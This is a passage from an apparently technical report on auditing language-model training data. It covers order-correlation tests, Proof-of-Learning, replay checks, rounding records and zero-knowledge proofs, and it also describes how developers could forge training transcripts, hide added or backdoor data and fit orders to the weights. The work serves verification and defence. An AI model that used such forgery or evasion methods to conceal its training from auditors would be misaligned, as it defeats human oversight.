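With a correlation of 0.01 and a million sequences, the square root is about 1,000, so t is about 10. A value that large would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻²³. With a correlation of 0.001, a million sequences would give a t of about 1, which would occur by chance about one time in six. Reaching a t of 10 at that correlation would take 100 million sequences, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation.

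The choice of reference model makes a large difference. In one comparison on 20 million tokens, testing `pythia-6.9b-deduped` gave a p-value of 0.21 with no reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B, and about 10⁻¹⁹ with `pythia-6.9b`, which is the same size and was trained on similar data in another order. Someone checking the first model in a new family may have no such similar model to use as a reference, and would need more text. The test needs only modest computing, though. Scoring a million sequences of 64 tokens with a model of this size took about 75 minutes on a single GPU.

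### Why random shuffling makes the p-value exact

If the weights have nothing to do with the published order, the positions are just labels randomly attached to the sequences, and any other way of attaching them was equally likely. If the outsider makes 999 shuffled copies of the labels, the real labels and each copy have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the highest correlation.

The argument works for any corpus because, although some sequences are far easier to predict than others, an easy sequence is as likely to come early as late. The outsider also doesn't have to know what else the model was trained on. This answers Zhang and colleagues' main objection to ordinary membership tests, that nobody can work out how often those tests would lead someone to accuse an innocent developer.

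The guarantee holds only if the developer shuffled the data at random and nobody chose the published order after looking at the weights. The t distribution approximates the result of actual shuffling. The approximation is very good for samples of this size, but a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ is best read as "far too small to be chance", not as an exact number.

A low p-value is evidence only against the hypothesis that the weights and the published order are unrelated. The model could still have had training outside the published run.

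### Results on Pythia and OLMo

For the Pythia models, Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 6.4 million tokens. Among models trained on the ordinary Pile, the p-value was about 10⁻²³ for the model with 1.4 billion weights, 10⁻¹⁴¹ for the one with 6.9 billion and 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for the one with 12 billion. (The main text says 100,000 tokens, while the appendix says sequences. Only the appendix's figure fits the results, because 100,000 tokens are too few to produce p-values this small from correlations as weak as those reported.) The test needed more text for OLMo models. With a million sequences, the p-value for OLMo 2 7B was about 10⁻¹⁴, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.008.

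Six models with no connection to the Pythia orders, including Llama 3 8B and a Pythia model trained with another seed, all had p-values above 0.1.

The team then tested 29 models that other people had made by fine-tuning Pythia models, which means training them further on new data. For 25 of these, the p-value was below 10⁻⁸ for at least one version of the order. The four failures all had 1.4 billion weights. Three of them had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 compared with about 3 for the original models, so the extra training had apparently damaged them.

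The p-values for all 12 OLMo models in the same experiment were below 10⁻⁴, and nine were below 10⁻¹³. Two of the three weakest results came from descendants of a model whose second-epoch order was unavailable, so the team had to use the first epoch's order, from earlier in training, and five million sequences instead of one million.

Other versions of the test need only text that a model has written. They matter less to someone who already has the weights.

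### The mislabelled Pythia model

EleutherAI first released two sets of Pythia models, one trained on the ordinary Pile and the other on a deduplicated version with near-copies removed. It later retrained both sets with more uniform settings and gave the older models names ending in "v0", according to the change log in EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the models against both published orders.

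| Model | p-value, ordinary order | p-value, deduplicated order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `pythia-1.4b-deduped` | 0.96 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
| `pythia-12b-deduped` | 0.93 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| `pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0` | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| `pythia-2.8b-deduped` | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| `pythia-2.8b` | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |

`pythia-2.8b-deduped` matches the ordinary training order instead of the deduplicated one, and the match is far too strong to be chance. The same test easily detected the deduplicated order in a model half the size, so a weak test probably doesn't explain the 0.91 here. Since the v0 model passes, the mistake must have happened during the retraining or the upload that followed.

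This would have been hard to find by testing individual documents, because the two versions of the Pile contain much the same text, though in unrelated orders.

The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* describes an independent check, which trained the model's published starting weights on each version of the Pile and measured how far the results were from the published checkpoints. Neither version reproduced the checkpoints exactly, but the ordinary Pile came closer in every comparison. In the most faithful set-up, the distances were 2.36 for the ordinary Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. When the test was repeated on `pythia-70m-deduped`, whose training data was not in question, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected. The post calls this "convincing but not conclusive evidence" of the mix-up, which seems fair for the retraining alone because the gaps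 were small. Together, the retraining and the order test leave little doubt.

The same post may explain how it happened. The files for `pythia-2.8b`, the model that was supposed to be trained on the ordinary Pile, were faulty. In one file format, each checkpoint was a copy of the `pythia-2.8b-deduped` checkpoint from the same step. In two other formats, all the checkpoints were the same and almost identical to the final deduped checkpoint, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. By comparison, the two v0 models, which were trained separately, had a similarity of about 0.45.

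So the last two rows of the table probably describe one training run under two names, which would explain their nearly equal p-values. If that run used the ordinary Pile, the "deduped" originals are mislabeled and the copies filed under `pythia-2.8b` are labeled correctly. The v0 version would then be the only 2.8-billion-weight model known to come from the deduplicated Pile.

EleutherAI has not publicly confirmed or explained any of this, as far as the record shows. Two of its staff helped the blog's author, one by confirming which software the original run had used. The post ends by saying that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files, which is a separate matter from the label. The model's own page, EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023), named the deduplicated Pile as the training data before the test came out, and no correction seems to have followed. The page for the 14-million-weight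 model, which joined the suite later, still states that all the models were trained on the same data in the same order.

The files weren't all fixed by October 2026 either. As a simple precaution, *Reader--Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) describes hashing every checkpoint file before using it and confirming that no two checkpoints have the same hash. In the `pythia-2.8b` repository, the files for steps 54,000 to 64,000 were identical to those for the final step, 143,000, so anyone who used them to study how the model changed around step 60,000 was studying the finished model. One outdated file was also attached to 77 different checkpoints. Comparing hashes was enough to find both faults, without statistics or training data. Both have been reported to the maintainers.

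### What a pass doesn't rule out

The fine-tuned models show the test's main weakness for checking a developer's claims. Most of them passed even though all had been trained on extra data after the published run. In another experiment, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights still reflected the order of its first 70,000 steps after 70,000 more, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Alice needs this durability to catch Bob, but it also means that she could have added any reasonable amount of undeclared data and still passed an outsider's check.

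Small edits to the weights can pass the test for the same reason. An edit that plants a backdoor but hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text would barely change the correlation. Some of the models that passed were averages of several fine-tuned models, so averaging does not necessarily prevent a pass either.

An outsider can catch one kind of undeclared addition. If a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch but started from someone else's open model, the weights should reflect that other model's training order, and an outsider can test for this if the order is public. Potts asks whether an edit to the weights that takes little compute could hide the connection, but leaves the question open. Training on text written by another model is harder to detect. In pilot experiments that Potts describes, the test detected this only when there was an enormous amount of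 such text, possibly as much as the other model's whole training set.

The test is better at detecting omissions. An outsider can run it on a single source, such as a set of safety documents the developer lists. If the model wasn't trained on them, its scores on them can't be related to the training steps listed for them. Unlike dataset inference, this needs no held-out documents, because the documents listed for later steps serve as the comparison for the earlier ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who won't publish everything could disclose just the relative order of the Wikipedia documents.

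The source has to be fairly large, though. At a correlation of 0.008, as for OLMo 2 7B, reaching a t statistic of 5 requires about 390,000 sequences of 64 tokens, or 25 million tokens. If the model read only a random half of the source, the correlation would be about half as strong, and the outsider would need roughly 100 million tokens. A few hundred missing documents would be far too few to detect.

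### An order made to fit the weights

In the copying case, Alice has no control over Bob's model, and the p-value protects Bob from a false accusation. When an outsider checks Alice's own model, Alice wants a low p-value and also supplies the order. She could train the model on a secret corpus, use the finished weights to score the documents in a more respectable corpus, and publish an order that puts the high-scoring documents slightly later. A correlation of 0.05 would be enough for a convincing p-value, and the order would still look random. Subtracting a reference model's score wouldn't help much, because she could also subtract one when she made the order.

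The remedy, as with the corpus itself, is to log a hash of the data-order manifest before the first training step. A shuffle that public code produces from a single seed is nearly as good. If a developer trained on something else and then tried a million seeds to find an order that matched the model, the best of them would have a correlation of only about 0.0004 with the scores for a standard Pythia run of 146 million sequences. In a random sample of a million sequences, that would add about 0.4 to the t statistic, which is negligible.

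A developer could also train on a secret corpus first and finish with the last tenth of the published order. The model would then do better on that tenth than on the rest, which would produce a positive correlation over the whole list. Committing to the order in advance doesn't prevent this. The outsider should cut the order into stretches and test each separately. The first nine-tenths would show no correlation with position, though they should show some in an honest run.

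That check is weakest for the earliest data, because its traces fade as training continues. For the first OLMo 7B model, a test on 64 million tokens of text still detected the first epoch's order after another 544 billion tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For the next version, after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, a test on 256 million tokens gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴. Intermediate checkpoints would help a lot, because each one should reflect the order of the data before it and show no trend in the data after it. A developer would then have to forge a whole series of checkpoints to pass.

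Nobody seems to have published an attempt at either trick, so it isn't known how well they would work in practice.

### Stages, repeats and imperfect shuffles

If a run ends with a stage that contains a lot of code, any model that predicts code better than the reference model does will show a positive correlation, even if it has no connection to the run. The test stays valid if the outsider applies it within one shuffled stage at a time. It doesn't work on a stage that the developer didn't shuffle.

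Partial shuffling is harder to notice. If related text stays close together, as Marin suspected of its first shuffle, neighbouring sequences tend to have similar scores. The sample then contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, and the p-value can be too small. Testing the same order on a few unrelated models would probably reveal a serious problem.

The test can still work when training repeats the data, as long as the manifest gives a separate order for each epoch. In `pythia-12b-deduped`, it detected the orders of both the first epoch and the partial second one. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a tiny model, with 3 million weights, on simple stories for ten epochs, reshuffling the stories each time. The finished model generally reflected the orders of the last four or five epochs.

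A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, may hold information about training order, as its likelihoods do. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned language models in six stages and found that the average activations for text about each stage's material lay along a straight line, in the order of training. A direction computed from only the last two stages also put the earlier ones in the right order, which the paper takes as a hint that someone able to fine-tune a model might recover information about its pretraining order. So far the result covers only a few distinct stages, each repeated five times, which is far from checking the order of millions of sequences that a model read once.

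## Training transcripts and partial re-execution

If a developer publishes checkpoints, an outsider can repeat part of the training by starting from one checkpoint, training on the listed data and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. This takes far more computation than scoring text with the finished model, but it can reveal data that the developer never declared, because extra training between two checkpoints changes the second one's weights. The order test can't reveal such data.

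To re-run part of the training, a verifier needs a training transcript consisting of the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. Each checkpoint should include the optimiser state as well as the weights. Amber's team did not save the optimiser state, so a verifier could resume the run exactly only from points where the original run had restarted with an empty one.

### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

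*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) first proposed the method as a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model if a thief claimed the same weights. The paper also proposed it for companies that divide a training run among outside workers and need to check each worker's share.

The prover saves checkpoints during training and records which data went into each batch. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent checkpoints leading to them from a random start. Jia and colleagues argued that doing this by working backwards through gradient descent takes at least as much computation as training forwards.

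By 2022, other researchers had found forgeries that took less computation. The forger invents a series of checkpoints that lead from a random-looking start to the stolen weights, then adds a little noise to the training examples until their gradients point from each false checkpoint to the next. A verifier who repeats one of these steps gets nearly the expected result. Reordering real examples, as in the data-ordering attacks described earlier, can have a similar effect. The forger can also choose starting weights that pass a statistical test for randomness but are already close to the stolen ones.

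Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the problem was worse than these attacks had suggested. Verifiers have enough compute to replay only a few segments, so someone who falsifies a modest share of all the segments will probably escape detection. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version until researchers understand optimisation in deep learning better.

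*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a later scheme for ownership disputes, in which each claimant submits the training code and checkpoints but not the data. The verifier constructs a small set of artificial images that would move the weights along the path recorded in the checkpoints, trains three new models on them, and measures how well those models classify real images. A path from genuine training should contain more information about real images than a forged one, so the new models should do better.

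Chang and colleagues presented the scheme at USENIX Security in August 2025. In tests on two sets of small pictures, the honest record beat seven forged ones for every type of classifier when the verifier used the largest artificial set (500 or 1,000 images). In those cases, the honest record's models were 1.07 to 1.41 times as accurate as those from the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes won. The scheme picks the most convincing of several rival claimants, so it is little use for checking a published corpus, where there is normally one claimant and the question is what data that claimant used.

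*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that a public trust supplying training data could use Proof-of-Learning to check that a developer had used no other dataset. The worry was that a developer might train on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. Replaying every segment would show whether this had happened, but it would mean repeating the whole training run.

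### What Proof-of-Training-Data has to show

Proof-of-Learning assumes that a cheater wants to avoid the computation of training. A developer who misreports the training data has already trained the model and may have plenty of computing power left over. Proof-of-Training-Data, a protocol Choi and colleagues defined in 2023, is therefore meant to resist any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more computation than the original training run.

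Suppose training on the data D\* produced the weights W\*. The verifier must accept an honest transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₁. If the prover names another dataset D, the verifier must reject the transcript with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Both error rates, δ₁ and δ₂, should be well below one half. Choi and colleagues call their tests heuristics and try them against known forgeries and some new ones, but they do not prove that the tests meet this standard.

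A dishonest developer could forge a training transcript by inventing checkpoints that no training produced, or by finding a different dataset that really does lead to the same weights. The second method is trivial if the developer can choose any initial weights, because they can declare the final weights to be the initial ones and train for zero steps.

### How close a replay has to come

To test a segment, the verifier starts from the reported checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the listed data and gets Ŵᵢ. The replay error compares this with the reported checkpoint Wᵢ:

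error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The bars denote the Euclidean distance between two sets of weights. The numerator is the distance between the replayed and reported weights at the end of the segment, and the denominator is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 50 in the report and 52 in the replay, and the two endpoints are 3 apart, the error is 3/51, or about 0.06. If the two movements were equally long but at right angles, the error would be about 1.41.

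A segment passes if the error is below a tolerance ε with high probability over the hardware's random noise. The error is divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment, because otherwise the same tolerance would be too strict early in training, when the weights move a lot, and too lax near the end. Raising ε lets more forgeries through, and lowering it causes more false alarms. The verifier can replay the same segment several times to measure how much honest results vary.

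### A jump in memorisation

Replaying a segment costs as much as training it did, so Choi and colleagues looked for something cheap enough to run on every segment. They used the effect behind the order test in the previous section, which is that a model fits text best just after training on it. For a passage *d* and weights *W*, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

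The jump is the change in this score over one segment:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Here is an invented example for a passage that the developer lists in segment 9:

| | Checkpoint 8 | Checkpoint 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss on held-out text | 3.30 | 3.28 |
| Loss on the passage | 3.25 | 3.10 |
| Memorisation score | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The jump is 0.13. The model got slightly better at predicting text in general, but much better at predicting this passage.

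To check the order of the data, the verifier takes some passages listed for a segment and counts how many have a jump above the median for the whole corpus. If the listed order is unrelated to the checkpoint, about half will. A count of 70 or more out of 100 would happen by chance about four times in 100,000. The test can show whether the model was trained on a passage between two given checkpoints, but not the order within that segment, so a developer could rearrange a thousand steps within it without affecting the result.

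The jumps also give a limit on how much data the developer left out. By definition, 10% of held-out passages fall in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. Passages that the model really trained on rarely fall that low, so listed passages that do are likely to be ones it skipped. The upper limit on the skipped share is

λ = share of listed passages in the lowest tenth / share of held-out passages in the lowest tenth

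If 4% of the listed passages fall there, λ is 0.4, and the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment. The derivation assumes that the skipped passages were chosen at random, but a dishonest developer has no reason to choose them that way.

### A seed computed from the data

Choi and colleagues leave the developer little freedom to choose the starting weights or the order of the data. As mentioned earlier, they compute the random seed from the documents' hashes:

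s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a cryptographic hash function, and ∘ joins values end to end. The developer picks *r*, a 32-bit number, to be able to run several experiments on the same data. Public code uses *s* to generate the starting weights and the training order. A verifier can recompute both from only the documents' hashes and *r*.

Making the starting weights and the order of examples depend on the training data, through *s*, blocks the known ways of building a false dataset. To make an example whose gradient points in a chosen direction, a forger must know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. But altering even one bit of the example changes *s*, which changes the starting weights and reshuffles the examples. The developer also can't secretly start from a model already trained on something else, because the verifier can compute the correct starting weights.

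The last documents in the shuffled order can serve as held-out text. This prevents a dishonest developer from putting unusually difficult documents in the held-out set, a problem described in the section on membership tests.

A developer can still try about 4.3 billion values of *r*, and can get more seeds by making harmless changes to a document. But each try gives an unpredictable result, so the developer can only keep guessing. Choi and colleagues also argue informally that almost no random start would lead to a given set of final weights. Swapping the hidden units in a layer rearranges the weights without changing how the network behaves, so training can end in an enormous number of equivalent sets of weights. The argument fails for simple linear models, where every start leads to nearly the same answer, and nobody has proved it for large networks.

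If the data arrives in large instalments, the developer can compute a new seed for each one. Marin could have done this when it changed its data partway through a run.

### Tests on GPT-2 and Pythia

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an older language model, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

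On average, the models had memorised each segment's text best at the checkpoint right after that segment. In the smallest Pythia model, this effect was weak near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, but in the largest it was still clear in the last few checkpoints.

The team then forged transcripts in several ways. In one forgery, they joined two GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint, as a developer might to hide the data the second run had trained on before that point. The weights appeared to move abnormally far at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data segments listed before it.

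A forger can hide the long movement by inserting false checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones:

W = aW_B + (1 − a)W_A

The team did this from the fifth checkpoint onwards and spaced the points so that the loss on held-out text fell smoothly. But no training had happened at those points, so the usual peak in memorisation was missing, and a 1% sample of the data was enough to show this. The forger could restore the peak by briefly training each false checkpoint on the listed text, though this would move the weights further and might itself be detectable.

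To test for omitted data, the team left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. The limit λ consistently distinguished honest segments from those with omissions, even when the omissions were small. A high λ is only a reason to replay the segment, since the true omission may be smaller than λ.

Added data was the hardest to detect. The team added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more from GitHub to one segment. The memorisation tests showed nothing unusual, because the model had still been trained on all the listed data. However, the weights moved further than in neighbouring segments, so the verifier knew which segment to replay, and the replay gave a different result from the reported checkpoint.

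Even the smaller addition was large for a poisoning attack. Five per cent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, roughly 60 times as many as in the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### What the checks cost

The full procedure in Choi and colleagues' published paper runs as follows:

1. Check that the last checkpoint is the released model.
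2. Hash the data, compute the seed, and derive the starting weights, the order and the held-out text.
3. Compare the starting weights with the first checkpoint.
4. For every segment, test the order and the limit on omissions, and look for sudden changes in held-out loss or in how far the weights moved.
5. Replay the suspicious segments and some random ones.

Step 4 requires computing the loss on the listed passages at two checkpoints, and on held-out passages and passages from the whole corpus at one checkpoint each. With a 1% sample, that makes four calculations, each on 1% of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. Based on the $2.75 million estimate for the larger Olmo 3 model, this would cost about $36,000.

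The 1.3% leaves out hashing and all replays. Replays are the only reliable way to find additions that the developer has spread evenly through training, because no single segment then stands out. If a share *q* of the segments is false, the chance that *n* random replays include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 5% of a large number of segments are false, a verifier who replays 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false segment. The table applies the same reasoning to the smaller Olmo 3 model, which would have about 1,400 segments if its checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart. It assumes that the verifier never picks the same segment twice and that replaying a false segment always exposes it.

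| False segments out of 1,400 | Replays for a 95% chance | Share of the training repeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 280 (20%) | 14 | 1% |
| 70 (5%) | 58 | 4% |
| 14 (1%) | 269 | 19% |
| 1 | 1,330 | 95% |

Replaying randomly chosen segments of training is a good way to discourage widespread cheating but a poor way to find a single bad segment. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute each replay needs. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, 60 replays would repeat only about 0.4% of the training. But if a developer concentrated the false data in a few places, it would then affect a smaller share of the segments, so 60 replays would be less likely to find it.

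### Admitted gaps

Choi and colleagues say their protocol would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. It therefore can't rule out copied books or a planted backdoor. Small edits to the weights can also pass. A developer might hide a larger addition by secretly lowering the learning rate, which would reduce how far the weights moved, or by combining several forgeries. Nobody had tested these combinations when the paper came out.

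The protocol also doesn't cover training on data that can't be listed in advance, because the seed must be derived from the data. This excludes most reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) repeats this limitation and lists proving that a model was not trained on a given dataset as a separate open problem. For a released assistant, the protocol might cover pretraining but not all of the later stages.

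The verifier also needs hardware that can repeat a segment, which for a large model could mean hundreds of GPUs. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat the chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then apply the same tests to the shorter segments, and could ask for further rounds until it had enough compute to repeat what remained. Confidentiality, which they consider a serious obstacle for commercial models, is much less of a problem when the developer has already published the data, code and weights.

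### Repeating a whole run from the same seed

An October 2026 replication shows why repeating the entire run with the original seed wouldn't identify the original weights, even for someone who could afford it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) twice repeated the pretraining of a model with 1 billion weights from DataDecide, a set of models that Ai2 trained on 25 different corpora. They used the original code, data and seed. The starting weights were bit-for-bit identical to the original's and the data order matched, but the GPUs and exact library versions differed.

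The team first tried the recipe on a smaller model with 150 million weights. They had decided in advance that its perplexity on each of eleven test sets should stay within 1% of the original's. The largest gap during training was 4.7%, and the largest at the end was 2.0%. A second, shorter run on the team's own machines differed from their first by a similar amount, so hardware noise probably explains the failure, and a verifier using the same 1% limit would have accused an honest developer.

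In short tests of the larger model, two runs on the same machine had different weights after one step. After 100 steps, the distance between them was about 2% of the size of the weights. At the end of the full run (step 69,369), the first repeat was 94% as far from the original as a model trained with another seed would be.

The team then gave the models the same safety training and measured how often each complied with 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around a model's refusals. The table shows how closely two models' compliance rates on individual prompts agreed, after correction for sampling noise.

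| What the two models shared | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretrained weights | 0.985 |
| The corpus, starting weights and data order, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The corpus only | 0.814 |

Repeating the run with the same seed produced refusal behaviour barely closer to the original's than a run with a different seed did. An outsider who repeated a whole run could confirm that the recipe produced a model of similar quality, but a mismatch in the weights or in individual answers would not be evidence of dishonesty. The attempt to retrain the mislabelled Pythia model met the same problem.

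Partial replay avoids most of this by starting each segment from a reported checkpoint, so the noise can grow over only one segment. Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but require more storage. For a model with 7 billion weights, a checkpoint that stores each weight and its two optimiser values takes about 84 GB at four bytes per number, so 1,400 checkpoints would take nearly 118 TB.

### Recording how numbers were rounded

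Any tolerance leaves some room for a forger, so Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to make a tolerance unnecessary in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The noise comes from rounding. Different types of GPU add numbers in different orders, which can change the rounded result. For example, if a computer rounds to three significant digits after each addition, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 if it adds from left to right, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers first.

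One method does the arithmetic with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits. This usually removes the differences between GPUs' results, since they begin in the last few digits. It fails when the exact result lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The developer therefore records the direction of rounding for results close to a halfway point, and the auditor copies it where necessary.

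Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three types of NVIDIA GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti). They trained ResNet-50 (an image classifier with 23 million weights) from scratch and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights. For every pairing of GPUs, the developer and the auditor finished with identical weights, which rounding without the record did not achieve.

When repeating the training produces identical weights, the developer and the auditor can compare hashes. The developer puts the hashes of all the checkpoints in a Merkle tree, and the auditor repeats the training and builds a second tree. If the roots differ, they work down the trees to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then has to repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one. The auditor in this scheme repeats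 the whole run, but the same records should also make it possible to replay selected segments exactly.

The prototype slowed training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and auditing by 1.3 to 1.7. Storage is a bigger problem. For GPT-2, the compressed records took about 20 MB per 512-token step. At the same rate per token, one 1,000-step segment of the smaller Olmo 3 run would need over 160 TB, and a larger model would produce more per token.

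Nearly all of these records are unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. The records could be far smaller if researchers could predict which values might differ. With coarser rounding, the auditor needed no corrections in these tests, but training took longer. The method hasn't been adapted to training spread over many machines, which every large model requires.

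A dishonest developer who knew the auditor's type of GPU could choose some of the rounding directions. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a small risk because there are few corrections per step, but the whole GPT-2 run would have about 45,000, which allows an enormous number of possible models. They argue more convincingly that a client who would accept any random data order has little reason to worry about the rounding, because the noise changed the finished model much less than reshuffling the data did. It is still unknown whether someone could use these choices to plant a particular behaviour.

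### Replaying steps while training is under way

Liu and Sharma described a newer approach in September 2026. Their software checks random steps during the run, on the developer's machines, so nobody has to store a full checkpoint for each one. At every step it records a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimiser's memory and a short summary of the weights, before and after the update. The state after one step must match the state before the next, so a hidden update between two steps would cause a mismatch. The software also repeats a random 1% of the steps and checks that the declared training code gives the recorded result.

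Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the software multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result. An edit to a few weights would almost certainly change this summary. To leave it unchanged, someone would have to alter many weights in a coordinated way. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, using full knowledge of the fixed matrix, and every attempt they report was still detectable from the summary.

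For a model with 2 billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In tests that spread the false data evenly through the run, the system detected substitutions, omissions and additions at about the rates the theory predicted. The statistical tests from Proof-of-Training-Data missed most of the additions.

If a developer put one undeclared document into each of 250 training steps, checking a random 1% of steps would have about a 92% chance of exposing at least one. If all 250 documents went into a single step, the chance would be 1%. Checking more steps would raise these chances, but each check repeats the work of a training step.

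The developer controls the computer that trains the model and produces the records, so the records are useful only if the developer can't fake them. In the practical version, a deliberately scrambled program signs each record, and Liu and Sharma assume that nobody can imitate or modify the program. That is a strong assumption, because the developer runs the program and may want to cheat. Liu and Sharma also describe using a cryptographic proof that the recording program ran correctly, which would be slower. The developer has to install either version before training begins, so neither can produce records for Pythia, Olmo 3 or any other model that already exists.

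## Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation of training

Replaying training steps requires computation from the verifier and tests only the replayed steps. With two other methods, the developer does most of the work and the verifier runs a quick check. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer publishes a short mathematical proof that the committed data and the stated algorithm produced the weights. With hardware attestation, the developer trains on a machine whose security chip signs a certificate identifying the data, the code and the resulting weights.

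### Checking a calculation without repeating it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it, which is useful to developers who keep their training data secret. Proofs are also useful when the data is published, because checking one can take far less work than repeating the calculation.

Training is mostly matrix multiplication, and a matrix product is much easier to check than to compute. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 2), and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. B*r* is (17, 23), and both results are (63, 143). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, C*r* would be (63, 145) and the results would not match. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this check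 takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

Proof systems use a related method called sumcheck, which also works on committed matrices that the verifier never sees. For exponentials and other functions that aren't sums or products, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

A proof of a whole training run has three stages:

1. The developer commits to the corpus and to the starting weights θ₀.
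2. At step *i*, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed corpus, that the algorithm turned θᵢ₋₁ into θᵢ, and that the proof for the previous step was valid.
3. The verifier checks the last proof, which covers all the earlier ones, and confirms that it refers to the released weights.

*ZKBoost* (2026) applies the idea to models built from decision trees. It defines the guarantee to be that anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm gives the committed model. If the corpus is public, an outsider can compute its commitment and confirm that the dataset used in the proof is the published one.

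### The largest models proved so far

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a chain for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Their system, Kaizen, took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give about 15 minutes, presumably from a later version. The proof stays at 1.36 MB however long the run is, but at 22 minutes a step, proving a single pass over 50,000 images would take about 48 days.

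*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proved each update to a network of similar size in under a second. The two times aren't directly comparable because the networks and hardware were different.

Later systems handle models a thousand times larger, but they prove much less. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers LoRA, and describes a proof that fails if the developer swaps in an unapproved example or skips or reorders an update. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves only the model's loss on that text. Anyone can compute that loss directly from published weights, and it doesn't show what the model was trained on.

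| System | What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | Every step of a run | 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | One LoRA step on one text | 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 3.7 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's loss | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations tested | Under 0.5 seconds |

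zkLoRA's commitments took up 136 to 233 MB per step, much more than Kaizen's proof. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) ran the public code and needed 12 to 47 seconds to check a step, rather than under 4. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it.

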